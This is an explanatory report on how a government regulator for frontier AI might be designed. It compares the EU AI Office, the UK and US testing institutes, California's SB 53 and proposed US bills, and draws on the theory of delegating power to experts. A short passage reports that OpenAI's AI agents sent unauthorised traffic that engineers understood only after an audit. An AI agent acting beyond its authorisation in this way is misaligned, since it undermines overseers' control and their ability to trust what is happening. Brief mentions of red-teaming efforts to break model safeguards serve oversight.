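# Designing a government regulator for frontier AI: public transparency and centralised control

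## What would a frontier AI regulator do, and what do openness and central control mean?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, built by a handful of companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. These models write software, analyse scientific data and work through long tasks with little supervision. Some of the same skills could help a person break into a computer network or make a biological weapon. Aircraft, medicines and nuclear reactors already have regulators, but governments are still deciding who should regulate frontier AI, how much power that regulator should have and how much of its work the public should see.

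The term "frontier AI" dates from July 2023, when Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, in *Frontier AI Regulation*, defined frontier models as highly capable foundation models that could endanger public safety on a large scale. A foundation model is one that a developer trains on broad data and that others can adapt to many tasks. They chose the word "could" because they wanted rules to apply before anybody knows what a model can do. Several of them worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Microsoft, so people inside the industry helped to frame the case for regulating it.

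Danger is hard to measure, so lawmakers have usually used computing power to decide which AI models to regulate. California's SB 53, archived in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations and keeps its heaviest duties for developers with yearly revenue above $500 million. Computing power is an imprecise measure because it stands in for capability, which in turn stands in for risk, as Anderljung and Korinek (2024) conceded in *Frontier AI Regulation*, which shares its title with an earlier paper.

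### The regulator's tasks

Before a company trains a frontier model, somebody has to set standards for how to test for dangerous capabilities, how to protect the model's weights (the numbers that training produces, which in effect are the model) from thieves, and which test results should stop a release. The regulator also has to find out that the model exists. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) sorts the duties a government can place on companies into four groups: giving notice before a frontier training run, describing physical and cyber security, reporting large data centres and large foreign cloud-computing jobs, and sharing safety test results.

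The next step is testing, in which officials or outside specialists try to get dangerous help from the model and break its safeguards. Before Anthropic released its Fable 5 model in 2026, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute, private organisations and Anthropic's staff spent thousands of hours on such attempts, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

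A regulator with licensing power decides in advance whether a model may go ahead. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) calls this approval regulation and gives aviation and nuclear power as examples. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies an aircraft's design and then, separately, the manufacture of copies. A reactor's developer needs one permission to build and another to operate. The AI equivalents would be a licence to train and a licence to release. Anderljung and colleagues saw a use for both, because thieves can steal a model, or its developer can use it internally, long before release. But they wanted licences only for the riskiest work, and only where milder rules looked inadequate. Anderljung and Korinek added that the company should have to show that its riskiest systems are safe enough, in a document called a safety case, because it has far more technical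 expertise than the officials who would otherwise have to prove them unsafe.

A regulator enforces its rules after a breach by fining the developer, naming it publicly or revoking its licence. In an emergency, it needs to act faster, by ordering the developer to suspend a model before a full hearing. Safety researchers are no longer the only people asking for that power. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, has asked for mandatory incident reports and for government authority to halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models.

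Anderljung and colleagues arranged most of these tasks into three "building blocks": processes for writing safety standards, ways to give regulators visibility into development, and mechanisms to make companies comply. Three years later, American law has advanced furthest on visibility, and SB 53 is largely a law about information. On standards, SB 53 requires a large developer to write, publish and follow a safety framework, its own plan for identifying and limiting severe risks, but lets the developer choose the thresholds in it. The act enforces compliance through civil penalties. It requires no licence, and a developer may release a model on the day it publishes the required report about it.

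Anderljung and Korinek described another gap in January 2024. They wrote that it was unclear what the government could do if the Commerce Department learned that a company was about to deploy a dangerous model without adequate safeguards. They mentioned the president's emergency authority and some powers of the Federal Trade Commission and the Energy Department, none of them designed for this purpose. When the government suspended two models in June 2026, it used export controls, which were not among their examples and were also designed for other purposes.

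### Why outsiders struggle to judge a model

The developer holds nearly all the evidence about its models. It runs the tests, keeps the logs and knows which models it uses only inside the company. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) describes the circular problem this creates. A regulator's jurisdiction over a model depends on facts such as its training compute, capabilities and uses, but the regulator often cannot compel a company to disclose them until it has established jurisdiction. Outsiders can at least experiment with models on public sale. Even for these models, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) found "systemic opacity" in key areas in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, written at the request of California's governor. They called for more transparency about how companies acquire data, their safety practices and the tests they run before release.

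Opening the files would solve only part of the problem, because the developer may not understand what it has built. Overall performance tends to improve smoothly as developers add data and computing power, but particular skills have sometimes appeared quite suddenly (researchers dispute how real these jumps are). Nobody can test for every task that a general-purpose model might do well. Anderljung and Korinek point out that researchers had been using OpenAI's GPT-3 for nine months before anyone discovered how much better it reasoned when told to think step by step. Developers can also see evidence without understanding it. According to *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI's engineers noticed some unauthorised traffic from the company's AI agents in May 2026 but understood its wider significance only after an audit in July.

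A frontier model changes after release as customers train it further on their own data, developers connect it to search engines and other software, and users find new ways of prompting it. Its developer can also lose control of it altogether. In 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within a week other people had posted them on several websites. The comparison with aircraft is weakest here. The FAA can approve a design and then require each copy to match it, but a frontier model has no settled design in that sense, so a certificate from launch day may describe something rather different from what people are using a year later. Anderljung and colleagues therefore wanted developers to repeat their risk assessments whenever significant new information about a released model came to light.

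### Who decides, and who can see

Whether to centralise control of frontier AI and how much to make public are separate choices, though arguments about AI regulators tend to equate a strong central agency with a secretive one, and openness with having many overseers. Centralised control means that one body makes the binding decisions about frontier AI, rather than several agencies, states, courts or private assessors. Transparency means that people outside a company or regulator can get information about it, but the term is of little use without specifying whose information it is and who receives it. Both centralised and dispersed control can be either transparent or secretive.

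A single authority can make decisions in private. On 12 June 2026 the US government barred all foreign nationals from using two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and the more powerful Mythos 5. Anthropic complied by switching both off for every customer. The company said the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern. Aydoğan Ağlarcı (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable 5, Mythos 5 after US directive*, reported that officials described the suspected weakness, a way around Fable's safeguards, only verbally. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, after talks about risks that Gold (2026), in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*, described only as "undisclosed".

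A single authority can also publish its decisions. Financial supervisors in the United States and the European Union publish their market abuse decisions online, naming the offender and describing the offence, and Anderljung and colleagues suggested doing the same for AI developers that break the rules. A frontier AI agency modelled on these supervisors could go beyond publishing punishments and publish its review of each model, including the ones it allowed.

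Oversight can be decentralised without being transparent. Anthropic has circulated a draft bill in Congress under which private evaluators, registered with the Commerce Department, would examine each lab and its models. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, from October 2026, the labs could pay these evaluators as long as the fee did not depend on the result. Evaluators would have 72 hours to tell Commerce of an imminent risk of mass casualties or of more than $1 billion in damage, and only a federal judge could then suspend the model. If only the lab and Commerce received the evaluators' reports, several parties would share the judgement without the public seeing any of it.

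The remaining combination is a published plan with more than one enforcer. California's SB 53 requires large developers to post their safety frameworks online, so journalists and rivals can compare what developers promised with what they do. The state can seek penalties for violations. New York's RAISE Act adds a second overseer, an office in the state's Department of Financial Services, and requires large developers to file disclosure statements with it.

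### Three flows of information

However, SB 53 belongs only partly on the open side. Information about frontier AI moves from the company to the regulator, from the company to the public, and from the regulator to the public, and a law can increase one of these flows while restricting another.

California's act requires developers to report safety incidents to the state, but not to the public. A developer must report a critical safety incident, such as an injury caused by loss of control over a model, to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If lives are in imminent danger, it must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours. Large developers must also send the office regular summaries, normally every three months, of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. The act exempts all these reports from the California Public Records Act, which lets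 residents request government documents. Instead, from January 2027, the office must produce a yearly report of anonymised, aggregated information for the legislature and the governor, leaving out anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. Officials may therefore know within about two weeks which company had a serious accident, while residents may learn only that an accident happened at some company, perhaps a year later.

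SB 53 weakens public access only in a limited sense. Residents had no access to these incident reports before the act, because companies had no duty to file them. The act exempts the reports from the ordinary presumption that people can request documents the state holds. This exemption may well be justified, since a company that expects attackers and competitors to read its reports has a reason to include less detail. But it still leaves the public better informed about what companies promise than about what the state does with the reports it receives.

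### The case for each side

One argument for concentrated authority is speed. If a model turns out to be dangerous after release, the regulator may have to respond within hours, and a single body with a clear mandate can act without anyone's agreement. The June order reached Anthropic at 5:21 in the evening, and the company announced the shutdown the same day. Another argument is expertise. Few people can judge a frontier model, and a country that spreads them over several offices may end up with no office able to argue with a developer on equal terms. Anderljung and colleagues thought this weakness could lead to regulatory capture, in which the industry steers regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. A single national authority also spares developers from differing state rules, which is part of the case that the sponsors of the FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US House of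 Representatives, make in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Central control also helps with security, because a file that explains how to defeat a model's safeguards is itself dangerous and is safer when fewer people hold it.

Those who favour openness and dispersed power argue first that regulators are likely to make mistakes. In a closed system, the only party able to point out an error is usually the company that gains from doing so. Anthropic claimed in June that the demonstration it saw had exposed only minor, known flaws, which other public models could also find. It may have been right, but outsiders could check neither its claim nor the government's. A second argument is that people who bear a risk have a claim to know how officials weigh it, which makes openness a matter of legitimacy. Bommasani and colleagues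 also expect more transparency to improve public trust, competition and accountability (the duty to explain decisions to a body that can question them and impose consequences). A third concern is abuse, because officials who can freeze a company's best product without giving reasons could use that power to settle a grudge. The administration that issued the June order had banned Anthropic from the Pentagon in February. This is not evidence of a link, but outsiders could not rule one out because the government had not published its reasons. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, objected to a related practice, government approval of who may use a new model: "I just don't like the idea of the government picking the customers," he wrote, as quoted in Hindustan Times' *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models, restoration begins tomorrow*. If several bodies share the power,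 a government that wants to punish or spare a company has to get more than one of them to go along.

Much of this disagreement eases when openness and central control are treated as separate questions. Speed and expertise are reasons to have a single body make decisions, but that body could still publish its reasons a week later. Security is a reason to keep some files secret, however many agencies there are. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that a supervisor read the full record of each important decision while the public gets a summary of who made it, whether anyone challenged it and what happened. The public would always know that a record exists, even if its contents were secret.

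The questions of openness and central control overlap in one respect. Everyone who shares in a decision has to see the evidence for it, so adding decision-makers means more people know how to make a model do harm. A country that wants to both disperse power and keep secrets will need more staff with security clearances and more secure offices, and its secrets could leak from more places.

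## Which regulators exist, and which are proposed?

Three main government bodies examine frontier models in Europe and the United States, but only the EU's AI Office can give developers orders. The UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) test models that companies agree to show them. Several members of Congress want a federal regulator with binding powers, but they disagree about where to put it, and Congress had passed no bill to create one by the start of December 2026. For now, the binding American rules written for frontier developers come from states such as California and New York.

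### The EU AI Office

The AI Office is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive arm, which appoints the Office's head and funds it from the Commission's own budget. In 2025 the Commission said the Office had more than 125 staff, including lawyers, economists and administrators as well as technical specialists. The Office enforces the parts of the EU AI Act that cover general-purpose models. The heaviest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", and the Act presumes that a model poses such risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the figure in California's SB 53. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold or learning that a model will reach it. This partly solves the circular problem of establishing jurisdiction over a model that only its developer knows about.

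These duties have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. The Office can now start by demanding documents and information. If the answers are inadequate, or if it suspects a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model or appoint outside experts to do so, and it can require access to the model and its source code. The Commission can then ask the developer to reduce the risk, restrict the model's availability in the EU or withdraw it. The Act calls these "requests", but the Commission can fine a developer that does not comply.

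A fine can reach 3% of the company's yearly worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million figure matters only for companies with a turnover below €500 million. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. The Commission can also fine a developer for giving incomplete or misleading answers to information requests, which are the mildest of its powers. The Office sent out such requests in August 2026, almost as soon as it could.

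A scientific panel of independent experts supports the Office. If the panel suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU, it can send the Office a formal warning, called a qualified alert, which gives the Office grounds to evaluate the model but doesn't oblige it to. The panel gives the Office access to specialists it would struggle to hire, and allows someone other than a Commission official or the developer to prompt an inquiry.

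The Act describes developers' duties in broad terms, and a voluntary code of practice that the Commission published in July 2025 fills in the detail. Companies that sign the code can cite it as evidence that they comply with the Act, while those that refuse, as Meta did, have to show compliance some other way. The Office can therefore judge most developers against a fairly specific text that legislators never had to vote on, although departing from the code does not in itself break the law.

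The Commission must publish a list of models with systemic risk, but its officials must also protect trade secrets and source code. A more serious limit on the Office is that the Act regulates models that companies place on the EU market. The Act probably doesn't cover a model that an American company uses only in its own California offices, however capable the model is.

### Testers and promises without legal force

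The UK's AI Security Institute sits inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which appoints its director. By its own account in 2025, it had about £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff, so it may well have more people who can test a model than the AI Office does. But no statute gives it power over developers, so it cannot demand access to a model, delay a release or fine anyone. No law obliges it to publish its findings, although it often does. The Labour Party promised in its 2024 manifesto to place binding rules on the few companies that build the most powerful models, but the institute still relies on developers' agreement.

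Companies have reasons to cooperate. The institute's testers find flaws before criminals do, and a company benefits from a government's good opinion. The arrangement's weakness is that the developer decides which version to hand over and how long the tests can last. It can also stop cooperating, and is most likely to do so when it expects bad results.

CAISI, the institute's American counterpart, is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Commerce Department. The department chooses CAISI's director. CAISI too tests models by agreement, and it has no power to license or fine. It has no duty to publish, though in 2025 it released a critical evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Its resources have been small. In 2024 Congress allowed up to $10 million to set up its predecessor, a fraction of the British institute's funding.

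CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which also administers export controls, the power the government used to suspend Anthropic's models in June 2026. A developer that turns down CAISI's testers knows that other officials in the department can do it far more harm than CAISI can. CAISI's requests may therefore be less optional than they seem, even though no rule sets out what happens to a company that refuses.

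Early that same month, President Trump had signed an executive order that asks developers to submit frontier models for a voluntary 30-day review. Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman from California, and Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman from Massachusetts, described the order in Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) and argued that a technology this important also needed a law. The voluntary system replaced compulsion only briefly, because the export controls on Anthropic's models followed less than two weeks after the order.

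The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is another attempt to do without a regulator. Trump signed it on 29 September 2026 with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, and said he would name somebody to oversee it. The Associated Press reported that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. A statute might require roughly the same things of a developer, and a company that has publicly promised them may find it awkward to stop. But the accord is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court the way California can enforce SB 53.

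### The FRONTIER Act's new office

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925, a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would create a regulator with binding powers in the Commerce Department. Obernolte and Trahan introduced it on 23 July. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would write the rules, receive reports of safety incidents, keep a register of large developers and license the private bodies that assess the largest ones. The Commerce Secretary alone would appoint this official. The department's other under secretaries need a presidential nomination and the Senate's consent, so the person with the most detailed authority over frontier AI would face less scrutiny on appointment than they do. The Commerce Secretary would keep the power to issue emergency orders, and would have to consult the Under Secretary about them but could ignore the advice.

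The Under Secretary would have to publish each rule in draft and take public comments before finalising it. Three sets of rules would be due within 180 days of the act becoming law. One would set minimum requirements for developers' safety frameworks, another would govern the private assessors, and the third would define which changes to a model or framework are big enough to need a new disclosure.

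The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* describes this rulemaking authority as "narrow", which fits the last of the three better than the first. A safety framework under the bill must cover nine topics, including how a developer sets its danger thresholds, protects its model weights and decides whether to release a model. The bill tells the Under Secretary to set minimum requirements for all nine and puts no explicit limit on how demanding they can be. A cautious Under Secretary might do little more than repeat the list, while a more ambitious one could set thresholds that SB 53 leaves to each company, and would then probably have to defend them in court.

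The bill sorts developers into three tiers, and a company in a higher tier also has all the duties of the tiers below it.

| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any company that has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations | A public report on each new model; a report to the Under Secretary within 72 hours of learning of a critical safety incident |
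| Large frontier developer | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of spending on AI development over the past three years | A published safety framework, a yearly outside audit, registration, and regular summaries of the risks from models used internally |
| Very large frontier developer | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of spending on AI development over the past three years | Continuing assessment by a licensed independent verification organisation (IVO) |

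Requiring companies to meet both a revenue and a spending threshold keeps small companies and universities out of the upper tiers, but it could also keep out a laboratory that raises several billion dollars from investors, spends it all on training and sells almost nothing. With revenue below $50 million, the laboratory would stay in the lowest tier and need neither a safety framework nor an audit, even if its model were the most capable in the world. A company that plans to keep its best model for its own research might be in a similar position.

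The Under Secretary could raise the thresholds by regulation but not lower them. Under the bill, the Under Secretary is supposed to consider improvements in algorithms and hardware when reviewing the thresholds. This is strange, because those improvements could require lower thresholds, which only Congress could set. The thresholds should come down, for example, if developers learn to build equally dangerous models with less computing power.

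Registration would work a little like a licence. Starting a year after the act became law, a large developer could not train, release or run a frontier model without a current disclosure statement on file. The statement would name the company, its offices, contacts and main owners, including, for a private company, anyone who owns 5% or more. The developer would renew it every year and pay a fee, and the Under Secretary would publish a list of the companies that had filed. But the bill gives the Under Secretary no power to reject a developer because its models are unsafe. The specific penalty for failing to register is $10,000 a day, or $3.65 million a year, which is very little for a company that must have spent at least $1 billion to count as a large developer.

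Breaking the main duties carries larger penalties of up to $1 million per violation, and each day counts as a new violation. A violation that lasted a year could therefore cost up to $365 million. Unlike the EU's percentage-based fines, this maximum does not grow with the company. The Under Secretary could not impose these penalties. The federal Attorney General, or a state attorney general who had opted in to the scheme, would have to sue. If both sued over the same violations, the state's case would have to wait for the federal one. A state could therefore act when the federal government had not, though the federal Attorney General could take over the case at any time.

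As introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, the bill would give the Under Secretary a lot of information about developers but little control over what they do. The Under Secretary could require an extra assessment of a very large developer at any time, and could see the unredacted report and the evidence behind it. No section gives the office's own staff the right to test a model or inspect a company's premises. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, calls it "a visibility bill at heart", apart from the emergency power. The Under Secretary would have to publish the register and, every two years, a review of the thresholds. Congress and the president would also receive a yearly report on incidents, with the companies' names removed.

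### An office without a budget

The main criticism of the bill is that it gives this office many jobs and almost no means of doing them. The office's only basis in the bill is one sentence in the definitions about who appoints the Under Secretary. No section establishes the office, authorises money for it or lets it pay technical experts more than the usual government rates. Fees from developers could cover only the cost of registration, the office's cheapest task.

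In June 2026 the same sponsors, Obernolte and Trahan, had released a more generous discussion draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Under that draft, CAISI would license the private assessors (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026). The draft also authorised $100 million a year for CAISI for three years and let it pay specialists above the civil service scale. The July bill does not mention CAISI and would create a new office alongside it, although CAISI already employs people who know how to test models.

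The office might still get money even though the bill provides none, because Congress usually decides how much an agency can spend in separate appropriations laws. The Commerce Secretary could also move CAISI's staff into the new office. Private assessors hired by the developers would do the most laborious technical work, so the office would need fewer people than one that examined every model itself.

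I don't find these answers sufficient, is the sort of thing a sceptical member of Congress might reply, because the deadlines are so short.

The 180-day deadline leaves very little time to find an Under Secretary, hire staff, and draft, take comments on and finalize three sets of rules. Ordinary federal rules often take more than a year. The office would also need its own experts, because it could license an assessor only after finding every element of that assessor's testing plan adequate.

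The largest developers would not have to hire an assessor until a year after the Under Secretary licensed the first one with room for a client. If the office lacked the staff to issue that licence, the bill's most demanding continuing duty would never begin, and no developer would have broken the law. Safety frameworks and yearly audits would fall due a year after enactment whether or not the office was ready.

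### The SAFE AI Act and its rivals

On 19 November 2026, Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy released an outline of a competing bill, the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act. According to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), the bill would require safety frameworks and incident reports, with civil penalties for violations and an emergency power to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger. Maloy said it would also have outsiders check the companies' work.

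Much of this matches the FRONTIER Act. The clearest difference from the July text concerns the states, which could adopt stronger protections of their own. Jacobs and her colleagues did not name the responsible office in their announcement, or give the size of the penalties or of the companies they would cover. They were still asking experts and the relevant committees for advice on the text, so their proposal was at an earlier stage than the FRONTIER Act. (Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, has proposed a different SAFE AI Act, under which NIST would lead the testing and verification of models.)

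The AI Kill Switch Act would instead let the Homeland Security Department order emergency action after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the director of national intelligence (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident*, 2026). Under Anthropic's draft, Commerce would be the only department that could ask a judge for a suspension. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called that draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, CNA reported.

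Some legislators want a new agency. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), a law firm's survey, lists a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar that would pause advanced AI development until a federal agency exists to protect the public from its risks. Abdul El-Sayed, a newly elected Democratic senator from Michigan, has proposed an independent AI safety agency. Where the regulator is housed matters because each department would approach the job differently. Commerce promotes American industry as well as regulating parts of it, while Homeland Security is used to emergencies but has less to do with a developer's routine work. A new agency could hire for the task but would take the longest to build.

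### Congress after the midterms

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the elections of 3 November 2026. Lau and colleagues report Democratic majorities of 56 to 44 in the Senate and at least 259 to 173 in the House. They also cite an exit poll in which more than half of voters said AI and data centres had heavily influenced their vote. Any bill that the old Congress hasn't passed when the new members take their seats in January lapses, and its sponsors have to reintroduce it.

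The FRONTIER Act had 11 co-sponsors by mid-November, according to Crowell & Moring, but its two authors no longer agree on it. On 19 November, the day the SAFE AI outline appeared, Trahan released a summary of a new version that would let stronger state laws stand, as Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reported. She had not released the full text by the end of the month. Lau and colleagues relay a Politico report that the new version would also widen incident reporting and add audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their successors. Obernolte had not accepted the changes, and Trahan might go ahead without him. The wider reporting and extra audits would add work for an office that had no budget of its own in the July text.

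Obernolte said on 22 November that Congress could still pass a bipartisan measure before the end of the year. Townhall's *Governors Admit They Don't Understand AI* (2026), from a conservative news site, says the measure is the Great American AI Act, which builds on the June draft. If Townhall has the name right, Obernolte is now promoting a successor to the draft that gave CAISI the main role, while the other author is rewriting the bill that gave that role to an Under Secretary. There may also be a Senate draft, which The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* attributes to John Thune, Amy Klobuchar and Ted Cruz, but the article gives no details of a regulator.

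Passage before January looks unlikely with few weeks left and the authors divided. The new Congress should be friendlier to regulation, but Democrats will still need Republican help. Most bills need 60 votes to get past a filibuster in the Senate, and Trump can veto whatever passes. To override him, the Democrats would need about 31 more votes in the House and 11 more in the Senate. The administration has asked Congress to displace state AI laws, while Trahan's new version and the SAFE AI outline would both protect the stronger state laws. This dispute could block a bill even if most legislators accept its plans for a regulator.

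Democrats also have to decide which of their own committees will be in charge. Lau and colleagues note that some incoming committee leaders have lobbied against a special House panel on AI because it would take over part of their work. A new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus has more than two dozen House members from both parties and plans to help write bills. Its leaders include Beyer, a sponsor of the SAFE AI Act, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican sponsor of the AI Kill Switch Act. They back different plans for emergency powers.

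The table compares the existing bodies with the two main proposals, using the July text of the FRONTIER Act.

| Body | Where it sits | Who appoints its head | What it can compel | Staff and budget | What it must publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | European Commission | The Commission | Information, access for testing, and limits on a model's sale, backed by fines of up to 3% of turnover or €15 million | More than 125 staff in 2025; Commission budget | A list of models with systemic risk |
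| UK AI Security Institute | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | The department | Nothing | More than 100 technical staff and about £66 million a year in 2025 | Nothing by law |
| CAISI | NIST, in the US Commerce Department | The department | Nothing | Up to $10 million for its predecessor in 2024 | Nothing by law |
| Under Secretary for AI Security (FRONTIER Act, proposed) | US Commerce Department | The Commerce Secretary | Reports, registration and extra assessments; the Attorney General or participating states sue for penalties of up to $1 million a day per violation | No staff or funding provided; fees cover registration only | A register of large developers and reviews of the thresholds |
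| SAFE AI Act regulator (proposed) | Not in the sponsors' announcement | Not in the announcement | Safety frameworks and incident reports, backed by civil penalties and an emergency power | Not in the announcement | Not in the announcement |

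## Why do democracies give power to unelected experts, and on what conditions?

The AI Office's officials are unelected, as the FRONTIER Act's Under Secretary would be. Democracies often give power to unelected officials, such as those who run central banks, medicines regulators and competition authorities. Many of these bodies are independent agencies, which means a minister or president cannot freely instruct or dismiss their heads. Most theorists who defend giving power to unelected officials still want limits on it. Those limits matter for frontier AI because its regulator may have to decide how much danger the public should accept.

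### Expertise and promises

James Landis, who helped design the US Securities and Exchange Commission, made the classic case for expert agencies in his 1938 Yale lectures, published as *The Administrative Process*. He argued that regulating an industry requires detailed knowledge of how it works, freedom to change requirements as conditions change, and quick action in an emergency. Legislatures have to deal with every subject, and courts hear only the disputes people bring to them, so Landis wanted specialised agencies that could write rules, investigate and judge cases. His argument suits frontier AI well, because a new model can make last year's safety tests useless.

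Cuéllar (2015), in *James Landis and the Dilemmas of Administrative Government*, describes Landis as also profoundly sceptical of democratic politics and keen to protect agencies from it so that expertise could develop. Landis accepted that Congress and the courts would set limits. But Cuéllar thinks he never fully faced the conflict in his plan between shielding expert work from political pressure and keeping government legitimate, which depends partly on that pressure. Landis later favoured a larger role for the president in overseeing agencies. *The Role of the Expert in Government*, an early attack on the faith in experts, dismissed one version of it as a "Mother knows best" school of thought with no place in a democracy.

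Expertise alone cannot explain why democracies delegate, because parliaments write very detailed tax laws and can hire their own experts. In the 1990s, the political scientist Giandomenico Majone's *The Rise of the Regulatory State in Europe* described how European governments were turning from owning and planning industries to regulating them. Majone (1998), in *The Regulatory State and its Legitimacy Problems*, argued that they gave so much of this work to independent bodies mainly to make their commitments credible. A government may sincerely promise a stable policy, but it will be tempted to break the promise before an election, and its successor may never have agreed to it. Giving the decision to an agency that does not face elections makes the promise easier to believe. Majone also saw merit in two common explanations, that delegation saves legislators the trouble of agreeing on details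 and that it lets them blame somebody else when a policy fails.

Majone's clearest example is the water or power company. It spends heavily on pipes or cables that have no other use, and once they are in the ground, politicians can win votes by forcing its prices below cost. A company that expects this won't invest enough. Some historians think this is why nearly thirty American states created utility commissions between 1907 and 1922, taking price regulation away from city governments that could not credibly promise to let companies cover their costs.

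Frontier AI has a similar problem, though the temptation is probably the opposite. A government that promises strict safety rules may relax them when a leading company threatens to move abroad or a rival country seems to be catching up. It may also tighten them without warning. In June 2026, the US government introduced a voluntary review of new models, barred foreigners from using two of Anthropic's models, and then lifted the ban. Neither developers nor the public could have planned for that. An independent agency would have found it harder to change course so quickly. This would help its credibility but could also make it slow to correct a mistake.

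### Where delegation should stop

In *Regulating Europe* (1996), Majone argued that agencies could decide questions of efficiency, but that elected politicians should decide questions of redistribution. An efficient measure can in principle leave everybody better off, so voters have less reason to fear that experts will use it against them. Redistribution takes from some people to give to others. Majone recognised that the two often mix, as when an environmental rule destroys jobs. When such side effects are large, he wrote, they create value conflicts "which only electorally accountable policy-makers should resolve".

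Some frontier AI rules fall clearly on the efficiency side. Hardly anybody gains when thieves steal a model's weights, so experts can decide how developers should guard them. Delaying a model is harder to classify, because it might protect people who would never have used the model while harming patients who would have benefited from research done with it.

Politicians who keep responsibility for such conflicts also need a way to overrule the agency. Majone thought this should be neither too easy nor too difficult, and should be visible to the public. His model was German merger control. If the Federal Cartel Office blocks a merger, the companies can appeal to the economics minister, who must weigh the office's findings against the benefits to the whole economy and obtain an opinion from a separate Monopoly Commission. Ministers can still allow the merger, as one did for Daimler-Benz and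 the aerospace company MBB, but they rarely try because it is so politically damaging. Majone thought the European Central Bank was too hard to overrule, since overriding its policies would mean changing a treaty with the consent of every member state.

By this standard, a Commerce Secretary who ignored the Under Secretary's advice about a dangerous model ought to have to explain why in public.

### Legitimacy and accountability

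Legislators can transfer their powers to an agency but not their legitimacy, as Majone put it, so the agency has to earn legitimacy another way. Fritz Scharpf, a German political scientist, distinguished two sources of it. Input legitimacy comes from participation, when people accept a decision because they or their chosen representatives had a say in it. Output legitimacy comes from results, as when people accept a central bank because it keeps prices stable. In 2013 Vivien Schmidt added throughput legitimacy, which comes from the quality of the decision-making process, including whether officials are open, consult widely and answer for their decisions. She warned that good procedure cannot make up for a lack of participation or for bad results, although bad procedure can undermine both input and output legitimacy.

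A frontier AI regulator would struggle to earn legitimacy from results, because its main task is to prevent disasters that may be very rare. A year without one might mean the regulator did well or was lucky. It would also be difficult to earn legitimacy through public participation. Anybody could comment on the Under Secretary's draft rules, but the developers would have far more staff and inside knowledge to draw on.

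Accountability therefore depends heavily on procedure. Majone called a duty to give reasons the simplest and most effective way to improve accountability, because it gives critics and courts something to examine. American courts have built on this duty. Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, explains that judges who cannot tell whether a technical decision was correct can still check whether the agency considered all the evidence and gave its true reasons, rather than ones invented afterwards.

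In 2007 the Dutch scholar Mark Bovens defined accountability as a relationship between an actor, such as a regulator, and a forum, such as a court or a parliamentary committee. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. If any of these parts is missing, Bovens would not call the relationship accountability. Publishing a report is therefore not enough, because nobody in particular has to read it, question its author or act on it.

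The June order fell short of this definition, because Anthropic says it received no detailed reasons it could question. The FRONTIER Act would do better. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, each emergency order would have to state its basis, and the developer could ask for a quick hearing at which the Commerce Secretary had to justify the order. A federal court could then review it. But these safeguards protect the developer more than the public. If the Secretary decided not to restrict a dangerous model, the developer would have no reason to complain, and people who disagreed would depend mainly on Congress to ask why.

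### Who should decide which risks matter most?

Stephen Breyer wanted to give experts a larger role than most of these theorists did. In *Breaking the Vicious Circle* (1993), written shortly before he joined the Supreme Court, he argued that the United States spent huge sums on small risks while neglecting larger ones. One of his examples was a New Hampshire waste dump whose last polluter was disputing $9.3 million of further cleaning. The site was a swamp where no children played, and its soil was already clean enough for a child to eat a little of it on 70 days a year without significant harm. The extra work would have raised that to 245 days.

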